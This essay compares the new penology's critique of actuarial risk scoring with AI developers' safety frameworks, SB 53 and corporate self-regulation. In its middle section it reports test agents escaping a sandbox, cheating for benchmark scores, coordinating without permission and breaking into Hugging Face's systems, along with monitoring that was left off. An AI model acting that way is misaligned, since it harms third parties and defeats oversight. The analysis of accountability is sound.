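# Criminology's critique of actuarial risk management and what it implies for AI safety frameworks

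## What the new penology and AI safety frameworks are

In *New Penology*, the American legal scholars Malcolm Feeley and Jonathan Simon (1992) argued that the aims of criminal justice in the United States had changed. Courts, prisons and parole offices had once judged offenders or tried to reform them, but increasingly they sorted people into groups by the danger each group posed and then managed the groups. Feeley and Simon called this style the new penology (penology is the study of punishment), and later critics built on the idea to criticize institutions that manage risk more broadly. Companies that develop the most capable AI models now also manage risk, under published policies called safety frameworks. Both cases raise the question of whether anyone still answers for harm when an institution manages risk. Answerability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain and justify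 a decision to those it affects. It differs from liability, which is exposure to legal penalty or compensation, and an institution may bear either one without the other.

### From judging offenders to managing groups

Parole, the release of a prisoner under supervision before the sentence ends, illustrates the change well because a parole board has to decide about one person and guess what that person will do.

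For much of the twentieth century, American parole rested on diagnosis. *From the Ne'er-Do-Well to the Criminal History Category* (Harcourt, 2003) describes how legal scholars early in the century wanted officials to diagnose the causes of each offender's delinquency and prescribe a suitable remedy. States gradually adopted indeterminate sentences, which let corrections administrators and parole boards largely decide treatment and release dates. Simon's *Poor Discipline* reports that nineteenth-century officials in California relied on work to keep former prisoners out of trouble. Parole there came to rely on agents' clinical skill only after the Second World War, when the economy had changed.

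Feeley and Simon called the older approach the old penology. In *The new penology*, a close reading of their texts, Slingeneyer (2007) suggests that a plural would have been better, since the label covers both retribution, which is based on what a person deserves, and clinical treatment, which is based on what is wrong with the person and whether it can be cured. Both focus on the individual. In Feeley and Simon's account, that focus weakened in the 1970s and 1980s, while American prisons filled at a rate that crime figures did not obviously explain. Imprisonment grew massively in a decade when reported crime rose only modestly and victimisation fell. Feeley and Simon traced the shift in penology through officials' language, aims and techniques.

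Officials stopped describing offenders in terms of guilt and moral character and began describing populations in terms of probability. In Slingeneyer's summary, crime becomes a normal risk, comparable to illness or unemployment, and the task is to predict it and soften its effects. For example, a parole board that used to consider whether a prisoner felt remorse or had responded to treatment would instead consider how often prisoners with similar records reoffend. The board still assesses the individual, but as a member of a subgroup. Feeley and Simon called the resulting criminology "an applied branch of systems theory".

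The aims changed along with the language, from punishing or reforming a person to running a system efficiently. Feeley and Simon first presented the argument in 1990 or 1991, at a small conference in California whose audience included state prison guards and the head of the corrections department. Feeley remembers them as bewildered. In an interview with Zysman and Sicardi, *¿Una justicia actuarial?* (2019), Simon said he had tried to appeal to them as people who had joined the profession to change lives, not to rearrange luggage at an airport.

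The new aim changed the purpose of parole, which had been to help people return to ordinary life. Slingeneyer, drawing mostly on North American research, describes parole becoming a period of surveillance before a nearly inevitable return to prison, with boards granting release later and less often and officers revoking it more. Feeley and Simon connected the new penology with talk of an "underclass", a part of the population that others regard as permanently poor and collectively dangerous. Anyone who holds that view will see little reason to pay for reintegrating parolees into such a community and will prefer cheap supervision.

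Cheap supervision requires a way to decide whom to supervise. The central technique is the risk instrument, a scoring tool that uses statistics from earlier cases to place a person in a risk group. Officials collect facts about the prisoner under headings set in advance. For parole, the headings Simon lists include earlier imprisonments, the type of offence, escapes, psychological problems and the prisoner's race. A regression model fitted to the records of earlier offenders gives each fact a weight. In its simplest form, the score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x is a fact and each w is its weight. The score determines the prisoner's risk group, and the group determines the level of control.

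If 40 of every 100 earlier parolees in a group went back to prison, the board treats a new member of that group as a 40 per cent risk, although that person will either go back or stay out. The reliability of these predictions also depends on the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurs in the population being assessed. When few people reoffend, even a good instrument will flag many people who would not reoffend.

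Once the groups are in place, officials can set a level of surveillance for each. Slingeneyer reports an example from Simon's work on parole, in which the agency kept "control" files for released prisoners with high risk scores, "service" files for those with high needs, and "minimum supervision" files for those low on both. The type of file determined in advance what work the parole officer would do. Prison is the highest level of surveillance. Its purpose in this scheme is incapacitation, since prisoners cannot offend outside while they are locked up, whatever effect prison has on their character. The lower levels include parole and the inexpensive forms of custody that Feeley and Simon singled out, such as electronic monitoring and custodial centres that offer no services.

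Scoring prisoners was an old idea by then. In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess devised a test of many factors to estimate whether a parolee would succeed, and Illinois adopted it. Stevenson and Cox (2026), in *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice*, trace such tools to a belief that crime comes mostly from an inferior class of people, tainted from birth. So an instrument that Feeley and Simon thought indifferent to the causes of crime grew out of a theory about those causes. By the 1980s its use had changed. According to Slingeneyer, officials had long classified offenders to match each one with a treatment, and they now classified them to spread scarce resources across the whole penal population.

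### What the essay on actuarial justice added

Feeley and Simon's second text, the 1994 essay "Actuarial Justice," extended the argument beyond prisons and parole to the rest of criminal law. Feeley told Zysman and Sicardi that he considers "new penology" and "actuarial justice" synonyms and chose the later name because it was more descriptive.

Simon had already used the word "actuarial" in work on insurance. *The Actuarial Community* (Stillman-Ashby, 2003) retells the case central to that work. The Los Angeles Department of Water and Power had charged its female employees higher pension contributions because women live longer on average, and in 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against it. People who thought like insurers found the ruling irrational because the calculation was sound, while defenders of individual rights welcomed it. Neither reaction satisfied Simon. In Simon's view, institutions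 increasingly exercise power by sorting people into aggregates, and an argument about one person's rights does not address that power.

The 1994 essay describes the same sorting at several stages of a criminal case. On the street or in the airport, officers use profiles, combinations of traits and behaviour meant to distinguish the typical hijacker or drug courier from other travellers. At sentencing, selective incapacitation would give long terms to offenders with high risk scores and shorter or less intrusive sanctions to the rest, a proposal that makes the length of a sentence depend more on the profile than on the seriousness of the offence. In *United States v. Salerno* (1987), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law allowing preventive detention, in which judges hold defendants before trial to protect the community. Feeley and Simon read the ruling as an open admission that such detention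 manages a danger and does not punish anyone.

That last example is weaker than it looked in 1994. Simon later conceded to Zysman and Sicardi that the procedure the Court approved was not really actuarial, because judges were making more or less clinical judgements about the person in front of them. The ruling still supports the claim about aims, since the stated purpose was to control risk, but it offers little support for the claim about techniques.

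Pretrial release was also where Feeley first noticed the pattern. In the early 1960s a young social worker in New York, Herbert Sturz, saw that people arrested for minor offences were sitting in jail because they could not raise bail of about $500. He helped found the Vera Institute, whose volunteers interviewed defendants about their ties to the community, such as a lease, a telephone account or a steady job, and recommended those with strong ties for release without payment. The scheme spread to at least dozens of cities. The law professor Caleb Foote had hoped for a meaningful constitutional right to bail, but the reformers passed it over. In *Reflexiones sobre los orígenes de la justicia actuarial*, Feeley recalls watching the ideal of a right to bail give way to preventive detention. He stresses that the people responsible were well-meaning liberal reformers, many of them his friends,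 so the critique can apply even when nobody acts in bad faith.

Slingeneyer notes that Feeley and Simon never attributed the new penology to a group of strategists, and that they thought it had failed to become the language of politicians, the media or the public, who still saw crime as a moral matter. Feeley has since described the claim in modest terms. Other criminologists disputed whether practice had changed as much as vocabulary. Feeley replied that a powerful new way of framing the penal process had become established, and that this matters even where officials carry it out badly or only in part. He told Zysman and Sicardi that people in the system are bilingual, switching between two ways of thinking without noticing.

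The new penology's position on responsibility is mixed. Purely actuarial reasoning treats the offender as a passive carrier of risk factors whose choices are irrelevant. But Feeley and Simon also took up what the criminologist Pat O'Malley calls prudential logic, in which governments hand part of the work of managing crime to potential victims, communities and offenders themselves. Under that logic the offender is a calculating person who chose to offend, so, as Slingeneyer explains, a severe sanction can seem both deserved and justified by risk. Stillman-Ashby disagrees with Feeley and Simon outright, arguing that moral judgement has not receded. On this view, officials use it to justify targeting particular groups, and victims now face moral questions about whether they took enough care. If Stillman-Ashby is right, risk management shifts blame at least as often as it removes it.

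### A safety framework in five steps

A safety framework is a developer's published policy for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, issued its first in September 2023. By late 2026 the other large Western developers had published their own. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind has a Frontier Safety Framework, and Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI have similar documents. These frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some laws now require them. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to write, publish and follow one. In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice under the AI Act agree to do much the same for their most capable models.

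Companies use different terms, but their frameworks follow the same five steps: choose the harms, describe a capability threshold, evaluate the model, attach safeguards, and accept or refuse the remaining risk. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) illustrates all five steps with its threshold for models that could help people with modest technical training make biological or chemical weapons.

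The developer must first decide which harms count. Anthropic limits its policy to catastrophic risk, by which it means the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The policy covers weapons, AI systems that might sabotage the institutions relying on them, and systems that could automate research in fields where sudden progress would upset international security. The company addresses other harms through its usage policy and its research on social effects. It uses its own plain-language definition of catastrophe instead of a statutory one, and deals with laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents.

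A capability threshold describes a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. In the running example, a model reaches it when the model can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to obtain and use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic background, but doesn't quantify "significantly". A second, higher threshold covers novel weapons and is somewhat more exact. A model reaches it when a well-funded team working on a weapon whose effects might match or exceed those of COVID-19 could use the model in place of one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit.

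A capability evaluation is any test or study used to find out whether a model has reached a threshold. For weapons, one direct method is an uplift study, in which researchers give one group of novices the model and another group only ordinary internet access, set both the same planning task, and compare the results. Testers can also ask the model expert questions or have specialists probe it in long conversations. Anthropic does not commit to a particular test. The company writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it has based its recommendations on strong arguments for safety instead of fixed levels. It admits that a drawback of this approach is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

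Safeguards are measures meant to reduce risk from the model. In the running example, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve a package it calls ASL-3 protections. Some of these guard the product. Classifiers, which are separate programs, screen what passes between user and model for dangerous content, and some trusted users get exemptions so that they can do legitimate work. The company also hires people to attack these defences, pays outsiders who find flaws in them, and gathers intelligence on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The other protections guard the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copied them could run the model without any filters.

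For developers in general, Anthropic recommends a standard based on what their safety measures achieve rather than on the individual measures. A developer should be able to make a strong argument that neither using its product nor stealing the model's weights will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. At the higher threshold, the same argument must hold for well-funded and well-staffed attackers. More dangerous models require more control, a structure familiar from parole.

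Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and someone has to decide whether to accept it. Refusing it could mean holding a model back, restricting who may use it, or stopping its training. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its recommended standard on weapons but says it cannot guarantee this while attackers continue to adapt. It therefore publishes Risk Reports, with sensitive details removed, in which it estimates the overall risk and explains whether it believes the benefits of its models justify that risk. It also aims to submit these reports to independent outside reviewers.

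When deciding whether to accept a risk, a developer can consider absolute risk, which is the whole risk its models pose, or marginal risk, which is the part they add to what rivals' models already pose. Suppose a rival's model already gives a would-be poisoner nine-tenths of the help that a new model would give. The new model's absolute risk is then large but its marginal risk is fairly small, and a developer who reports only the marginal risk gives the public a true but incomplete account. Anthropic changed its position on this distinction in 2026. Its earlier policy committed the company to reducing the absolute risk of its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Its current policy separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and does not commit it to following those recommendations unilaterally.

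### The charges

Feeley and Simon wrote about the penal system, and neither they nor the later criminologists introduced so far applied the argument to AI safety frameworks. Feeley came closest when he told Zysman and Sicardi that algorithms are the new penology under a nicer name and will have all the same problems, but he meant the algorithms courts use on defendants. The comparison with AI developers is therefore this report's own. Four charges need to be tested, since a charge that holds against a parole board may not hold against a company or may need different wording.

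- Risk management hides value choices. Slingeneyer describes a penal system that presents itself as rational and independent of moral values, and whose categories pass for objective because they came from statistics. Yet someone chose the cut-off between a medium and a high risk. Someone at an AI developer likewise decides how much help to a would-be poisoner is "significant" help.

- It ignores causes. A parole board can use a risk score without any view on why people commit crimes. A developer can filter questions about pathogens without any view on why a person would want a weapon, or why companies are building models that could help.

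- It measures itself. Feeley and Simon observed penal agencies judging their performance by internal indicators instead of social results, and a developer could do the same by counting the jailbreaks its testers have closed.

- It dissolves responsibility. The parole officer followed the file, the file followed the score, and the score came from other people's records. When supervision fails, Slingeneyer adds, the system can pass the failure on to the offender, who was supposed to make it work. A developer whose model helped someone build a weapon would have its own candidates: the user who broke the rules, the evaluators who found no danger, or the rival whose model would have given the same help.

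## Who takes the offender's place: the model, the user or the company

Feeley and Simon described a state that classified people who were mostly poor and had little power to answer back. An AI safety framework has no parolee, so anyone applying the critique to one must first decide whether the model, the user or the company takes the offender's place. The company tests the model's abilities and screens the user's requests. It also judges itself, because it creates the risk it measures.

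The choice matters because the moral objection to risk scoring has several parts, and not all of them apply to the model, the user or the company. Officials treat a parolee as a member of a group, and act on what the parolee may do as well as on what the parolee has done. The parolee can't easily argue with the score, and has far less power than the institution that produced it.

| In the offender's place | Who classifies | On what evidence | What can follow |
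|---|---|---|---|
| Parolee | A parole board or agency | Personal history, weighted by the records of earlier offenders | Closer supervision or a return to prison |
| Model | The developer that built it | Tests of what it can do | Stronger safeguards, delay or deactivation |
| User | The developer whose product the person uses | What the person types, and sometimes who the person is | A refusal, a ban, a report to the police, or special access |
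| Company | Mostly the company itself | Its own tests and reports | Whatever its framework or the law requires |

### The model and the break-in at Hugging Face

A developer classifies a model by what it could do, often before the model has done anything. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in an unofficial copy, takes the same approach. It requires large developers to describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. Part of the definition of that risk borrows from criminal law. It covers a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft "if the conduct had been committed by a human". The risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from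 a single incident. The law therefore describes the model as it would an offender but places the duties on the developer.

Feeley and Simon remarked that in actuarial criminology the numbers generate the subject. A police officer could not pick out a "high-rate offender" on the street, because the category exists only once an analyst has counted offences and set a cutoff. A model above a capability threshold is partly similar, since the developer defined the category it belongs to. But the parolee existed before anyone scored him, whereas the developer builds the model, trains its behaviour, chooses the test and sets the threshold. The developer therefore produces the subject much more literally than any parole board did.

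In July 2026 a developer's test also produced the offence. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) explained in its first statement, on 21 July, that the models were less likely to refuse such tasks and ran without the filters used in its products, because the aim was to estimate their maximum ability. Agents, copies of a model working through many steps on their own, escaped from the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test.

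Hugging Face was the main victim. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and it reported the incident to law enforcement. It did not yet know whose model had attacked it. OpenAI later said that its agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, and used accounts on four other online services. Neither company has disclosed harm close to the figures in the California definition.

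The victim therefore gave the first public explanation. OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on 19 July, connected it with Hugging Face on 20 July, and announced on 21 July that OpenAI's models were responsible. OpenAI published a fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and a technical report on 26 August. The security firm CrowdStrike advised on the investigation. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately investigated the models' behaviour and published their own findings.

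Much of OpenAI's account concerns what was wrong with the models. It lists four patterns: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting goals from other agents. In the reasoning the agents wrote as they worked, one described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized", and some others declined to take part. If a human intruder had written "arguably unauthorized", a prosecutor would offer it as evidence of intent.

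No court can try the model, though. OpenAI deactivated the main model, encrypted it and cut off researchers' access to it. This was almost pure incapacitation, not punishment, and it rested on the reasoning that Feeley and Simon saw in the *Salerno* ruling, where detention was meant to manage a danger. OpenAI also began work on training that would teach its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. That is closer to the old penology, which hoped to reform offenders, except that the training applies to later models instead of the offender.

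Most of the moral objection to actuarial risk management fails when the model takes the offender's place. A parolee can complain that other people's records should not decide his freedom, but evaluators test the model itself. Restricting access to its weights also takes nothing comparable to a prisoner's liberty from anyone. This conclusion would change if models had interests that confinement could harm. The charge that risk management removes responsibility doesn't depend on whether they have such interests.

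Putting the model in the offender's place can obscure the role of the people who set up the test, which OpenAI's own findings show. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Staff had set the agents to work on problems that may have had no solution. A training run that contributed to the main model had also reinforced attempts to cheat by probing the surrounding systems, and these attempts had become more common during the run.

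OpenAI also had monitoring software that scans a model's reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI left out the filters because it wanted to measure the models at full strength, but this doesn't explain the missing monitors, since watching a model's reasoning need not lower its score.

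There was also a warning in late May, when an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how significant the warning was, and the tests resumed. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In the accompanying post, the company wrote "should have", which is better for answerability because it admits that somebody had a duty to act. OpenAI answered for the incident as a company, and in considerable detail, but the post doesn't name the person who decided to resume testing.

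Axios also reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing. Similar incidents at three companies suggest a problem in how developers run such tests, which makes it harder to blame one badly behaved model. Legislators have anticipated that defendants might blame the model. *AB 316* (2025), a California Senate committee analysis, describes a bill to stop them from arguing in court that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

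### The user, the filter and the police

A mistaken classification can wrong a user, though it does no obvious wrong to a model. *Craig v. Boren* (1976), an American sex discrimination case, illustrates the principle. It concerned a state law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women for certain drinks. The state cited statistics, including a study in which police had arrested 2 per cent of young men and 0.18 per cent of young women for drunk driving. The Supreme Court still struck down the law. Although young men were arrested at more than ten times the rate of young women, the law also restricted the 98 per cent of young men who had not been arrested.

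Opponents of sentencing by risk score argue that courts should apply the same principle to defendants. They say a judge should not lengthen a sentence because the defendant is male, unemployed or from a neighbourhood with a lot of crime, even if each fact predicts reoffending. Their second complaint, which gets less attention, is that a score estimates how dangerous someone is, but a judge who wants to prevent crime needs to know how much a particular sentence would change that danger.

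No institution can avoid generalising. A state sets one blood-alcohol limit for all drivers rather than testing how well each one drives after drinking. Slobogin (2021) defends risk instruments against attacks on their accuracy and fairness, but would restrict their use. The law would set a range of sentences according to what the offender deserves, and expert parole boards would use risk assessments to choose within it. The offence would therefore limit how much a prediction could lengthen the sentence.

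The constitutional rule binds governments but not private companies. The moral argument covers both, and it applies directly when AI developers screen users' accounts or give approved users access that others do not get.

Hugging Face encountered both in the same month. While investigating the break-in, its staff tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with commercial AI models. The providers' filters could not distinguish investigating an attack from carrying one out, so they blocked the requests. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model they could download and run on their own machines. Soon afterwards, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which helps defenders use its models to find and fix weaknesses.

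Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models, and the filters may well be justified. But the remedy went to a well-known company that had just suffered a famous attack. An independent researcher with the same innocent purpose has the same claim to access but far less chance of pressing it successfully. The Vera Institute's bail interviews helped defendants who could show a lease or a steady job, while the general right to bail did not advance. Vetted access may likewise help people who can prove they are respectable and leave everyone else subject to the filter.

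The case of Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, is harder because people accused OpenAI of doing too little. In June 2025 an automated system flagged a ChatGPT account whose owner had described scenarios of gun violence over several days. According to The Decoder, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and management decided against it. OpenAI banned the account. DW (2026) reported that on 10 February 2026 the account's owner, who was 18, killed two family members at home, then killed five children and a teacher at a local school, and then died by suicide.

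According to The Republic, OpenAI's policy was to contact the police only when it saw a credible and immediate danger that a user would seriously injure someone else. The company said it had found no sign of such planning in this account. *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, in which the law firm Edelson attacks the decision not to contact the police, reports that OpenAI defended its high threshold by telling a Canadian newspaper that too many referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

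A made-up example shows why the worry is reasonable. Suppose a service has 300 million users, 100 of whom are planning serious violence. Its screening software catches 90 of them and wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the rest, or about 3,000 people. If the company reported everyone flagged to the police, about 97 per cent of the reports would concern people with no such plan. Even remarkably accurate software would produce mostly false reports, because so few users are planning violence.

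But this arithmetic justifies a high threshold only when software acts alone. In the Tumbler Ridge case, employees had read what one person had written, and Edelson says some of them wanted to contact the police. By then the question was what this user intended, and the proportion of flagged users who turn violent was of very little help in answering it. A company that has reviewed a user individually can't use group statistics to excuse the result.

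In a letter to Canada's minister for AI on 26 February, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote that the company had made its referral criteria more flexible because a user might pose an imminent risk without discussing the target, means and timing of an attack (O'Leary, 2026). Under the new criteria, she wrote, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June. The company had begun refining the criteria with outside experts "several months" earlier, which was before the shooting. O'Leary does not mention any review of the accounts OpenAI had already banned.

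The ban was a weak measure. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that the same person had used a second account, despite a system for detecting people who return after a ban. The neglected complaint about risk scores applies well here, because the company had estimated how dangerous the user was and closed the account, but closing it did not necessarily change what the user would do next. O'Leary promised better detection that would "prioritize identifying the highest risk offenders", which resembles the language of parole agencies in the 1980s.

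The looser criteria also move OpenAI closer to the practice that Feeley and Simon criticised. A reviewer who no longer needs to find a target, a weapon and a date as evidence of a particular plan has to rely more on a general impression of danger. That reviewer will probably report more people like the Tumbler Ridge shooter, along with more people who would never have hurt anyone. This may be the right trade, but it means that when the public demands that OpenAI take more responsibility, it is also asking the company to predict more.

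The moral objection applies almost fully to the user, who is a person with much less power than the institution and who may suffer for resembling someone else. But the families in Tumbler Ridge have a moral claim too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and DW quotes the premier of British Columbia, David Eby, calling the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

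Slobogin designed his arrangement for prisoners, but it suggests one way to respect both claims. A company could look more closely at an account on the basis of a prediction alone. It would need proof that a user broke the rules before banning them, and evidence about that particular person before reporting them to the police. An employee would have to weigh that evidence and record the reasons for the decision. A wrongly reported user could then contest those reasons, and a bereaved family could ask to see them.

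### The company that classifies itself

In the third case the company classifies itself, as if a prisoner wrote the parole questionnaire, filled it in and then chose the level of supervision. The likely worry about such a system is that it would be too lenient. Criminologists who study corporations do usually complain of leniency, whereas critics of penology complain of harshness.

The law does classify companies to some extent. Under SB 53, a business is a "large frontier developer" if it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Here too, numbers define the group, so a careful company falls into the same group as a reckless one. Yet this seems much less troubling than sorting defendants by sex or income. The group consists of wealthy organisations that chose their line of business and can afford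 lawyers, and they face duties to publish and report rather than prison.

In *Enforced Self-Regulation* (1982), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite offered a qualified defence of letting companies regulate themselves. He drew on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at 50 transnational companies, and with many officials. He thought governments would never be able to afford enough inspectors. In 1968 an association of American securities dealers inspected 45 per cent of its members, while in 1969 government inspectors reached only 5.5 per cent of the dealers outside it. At an Australian drug factory Braithwaite visited, three inspectors from the American parent company arrived unannounced twice a year and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect him.

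Insiders can also find things that outsiders can't. One manager suspected that his laboratory staff were recording weak batches of a drug as full strength, so he occasionally slipped understrength samples among the others to see whether they would notice. AI developers have a similar advantage. OpenAI could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in from its agents' written reasoning and from messages on its own systems. An outside investigator could have read that material only with the company's help or under a legal order.

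Braithwaite called it the fundamental weakness of voluntary self-regulation that a company may be able to regulate itself but unwilling to. Companies will stop violations that cost them money, and many that cost nothing to stop, but they will commonly ignore recommendations that go further. He proposed making self-regulation compulsory. Each company would write rules suited to its own business, and a government agency would approve them or send them back after hearing from citizens' groups. The company would pay for an independent group of internal inspectors, whom the agency would audit. Breaking the company's own rules would be an offence. Ayres and Braithwaite later included a revised version of the proposal in their book on responsive regulation.

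SB 53 has some of this, since it binds large developers to their own frameworks, but it doesn't require an agency to approve those frameworks first. It also lacks the measure Braithwaite considered strongest, which would make the head of a company's compliance group criminally liable for failing to tell the regulator whenever management overruled the group.

That duty might have alerted a regulator in only one of the two OpenAI cases. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's management decided against a step that some staff favoured. If those staff had belonged to a formal compliance group and had issued a directive, a regulator would have learned of the disagreement in the summer of 2025. Before the Hugging Face break-in, as far as OpenAI has disclosed, nobody overruled anyone. One team had seen the warning signs, but the leaders responsible for the response did not understand them, so OpenAI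 would have had no decision to report.

Braithwaite acknowledged that the most likely abuse was companies writing rules that helped them evade the spirit of the law, and that their lawyers would study the drafts more closely than any official would. He conceded that there was no satisfactory answer, except that companies also find loopholes in government rules. For some hazards he ruled out company rules altogether. Coal dust can ruin miners' lungs, so he wanted a national limit on it and wanted mines that could not meet the limit to close. The same distinction applies to AI, though he was writing about mines, drug factories and accounting. A developer may know best how to arrange its own monitoring, but that gives it no special authority to decide how much help with a biological weapon the public should tolerate.

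How a regulator should respond also depends on why a company breaks the rules. In a 1984 essay on the criminology of the corporation, Robert Kagan and John Scholz described three images of the firm that does so. The amoral calculator breaks rules when that is profitable, the political citizen breaks rules it considers unreasonable, and the incompetent organisation breaks them through bad management. The first calls for penalties, the second for persuasion and the third for advice. The warning signs that got lost inside OpenAI look most like incompetence. But monitoring takes computing power, and the company has said that its new controls slow research, so a sceptic could argue that the earlier gaps were calculated. The published facts don't settle which explanation is right, and a company writing its own account has an obvious reason to prefer incompetence.

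The sociologist Fiona Haines adds that regulators deal with three kinds of risk at once. In *The Paradox of Regulation* (2011), actuarial risk is the harm that experts try to estimate and reduce, socio-cultural risk is the threat to people's sense of security and belonging, and political risk is the threat to a government's legitimacy. All three were present after Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's threshold addressed only the actuarial risk that a given user would hurt someone. The town had also lost its sense of safety, and ministers had to show that they could protect the public from a foreign company's product. New criteria and a direct line to the police might reduce the political risk without preventing many attacks, though OpenAI says it began changing the criteria before there was any public anger.

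Stronger methods than this exchange of meetings and letters are available against companies. *The Limits of Economism in Controlling Harmful Corporate Conduct* (1982) argues that deterrence, rehabilitation and incapacitation, which had largely lost credibility as ways to control common crime, have considerable force against corporate crime. Braithwaite and Geis, in *On Theory and Action for Corporate Crime Control*, add public disgrace to the list and argue that corporate crime is a more feasible target than traditional crime. This may be because a court can order a company to change its procedures and then check that it has done so, while a prison cannot do the same with a person's character. If this is right, the old penology that officials abandoned for parolees may suit AI developers well.

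Braithwaite (2022) observes that a national justice system cannot secure accountability by itself when the most culpable companies may be offshore, a problem he calls intractable for small economies. Canada's economy is not small, but it faced a similar problem because the deaths occurred in British Columbia and OpenAI's offices are in San Francisco. Canadian ministers met with the company and, two days later, received a list of commitments that the company had worded itself.

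The complaint about unfair treatment, then, hardly applies to the company, which is powerful, knows the evidence better than anyone, and can contest any classification an outsider proposes. The concern about answerability becomes more serious, because a company that investigates itself has a large say in who looks like the offender, whereas a parole board had only the parolee to consider. OpenAI could describe the Hugging Face break-in largely as the misbehaviour of a model, and the Tumbler Ridge decision as a matter of what one user had or hadn't written.

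## Whether capability thresholds are actuarial

A parole board that rates a prisoner as high-risk and a developer that places a model above a capability threshold are both sorting cases into groups, but "actuarial" means something narrower than sorting. Simon took the word from his work on insurance, where actuaries set prices by counting the outcomes of many similar past cases. AI developers can be actuarial in that sense only if they have similar past cases whose outcomes they can count.

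### How a risk instrument works

Suppose a state builds a new parole instrument by following 5,000 released prisoners for three years and recording who returns to prison. It fits a regression to those records and turns the weights into points: three for a first arrest before age 18, two for each earlier prison term, and one for having no job. A man with an early arrest, two prison terms and no job scores eight. If 45 per cent of the prisoners in the study with eight points or more returned to prison, the state may call that group high-risk, but the records don't determine where "high" should begin.

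Real instruments follow this pattern. In *Punishing Risk*, the American law professor Erin Collins (2018) describes them as "criminal history plus", since every tool counts past crime and only the other factors vary. Those include fixed factors, such as age at first offence, and changeable ones, such as employment or addiction. The developers also choose which outcome a tool predicts. Some tools predict rearrest for an offence of any severity, even if no charge follows, and others predict only a new felony conviction. The same person could be rated high-risk by one tool and low-risk by another just because the developers chose different outcomes.

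How much a high score should worry a parole board depends heavily on the base rate. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prisoners will reoffend, and a tool correctly classifies 70 per cent of those who will and 70 per cent of those who won't. It flags 140 of the 200 who will reoffend and 240 of the 800 who won't. Only 37 per cent of the 380 people flagged will reoffend, so the tool is wrong about most of them.

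This is because a flag multiplies the odds by the same amount whatever they were to begin with. This tool flags 70 per cent of reoffenders and 30 per cent of everyone else, so a flag multiplies the odds of reoffending by 70/30, or about 2.3. The odds start at 200 to 800, or 1 to 4. A flag raises them to 7 to 12, or 7 in 19, which is the same 37 per cent. When the outcome is rarer, the odds start lower, so they are also lower after a flag.

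| Reoffenders per 1,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 70% |
| 200 | 140 | 240 | 37% |
| 20 | 14 | 294 | 4.5% |

An agency can test its tool by waiting three years and counting who came back. It can then correct the weights or abandon the tool. Critics have also checked the scores. Collins cites a 2018 study in which computer scientists found that a popular instrument predicted no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice.

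### Ruling a capability out

A developer has no comparable records for the worst harms its safety framework covers. Nobody can collect 5,000 earlier models and note which ones helped cause a catastrophe. The developer has plenty of facts about a model (the x's in the parole formula) but no outcomes, so it can't fit the weights.

Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union, staff instead run tests before deployment that measure proxies for dangerous ability. They decide in advance which scores would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. They also consider other evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and longer studies by outside organisations. The company then reaches "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence".

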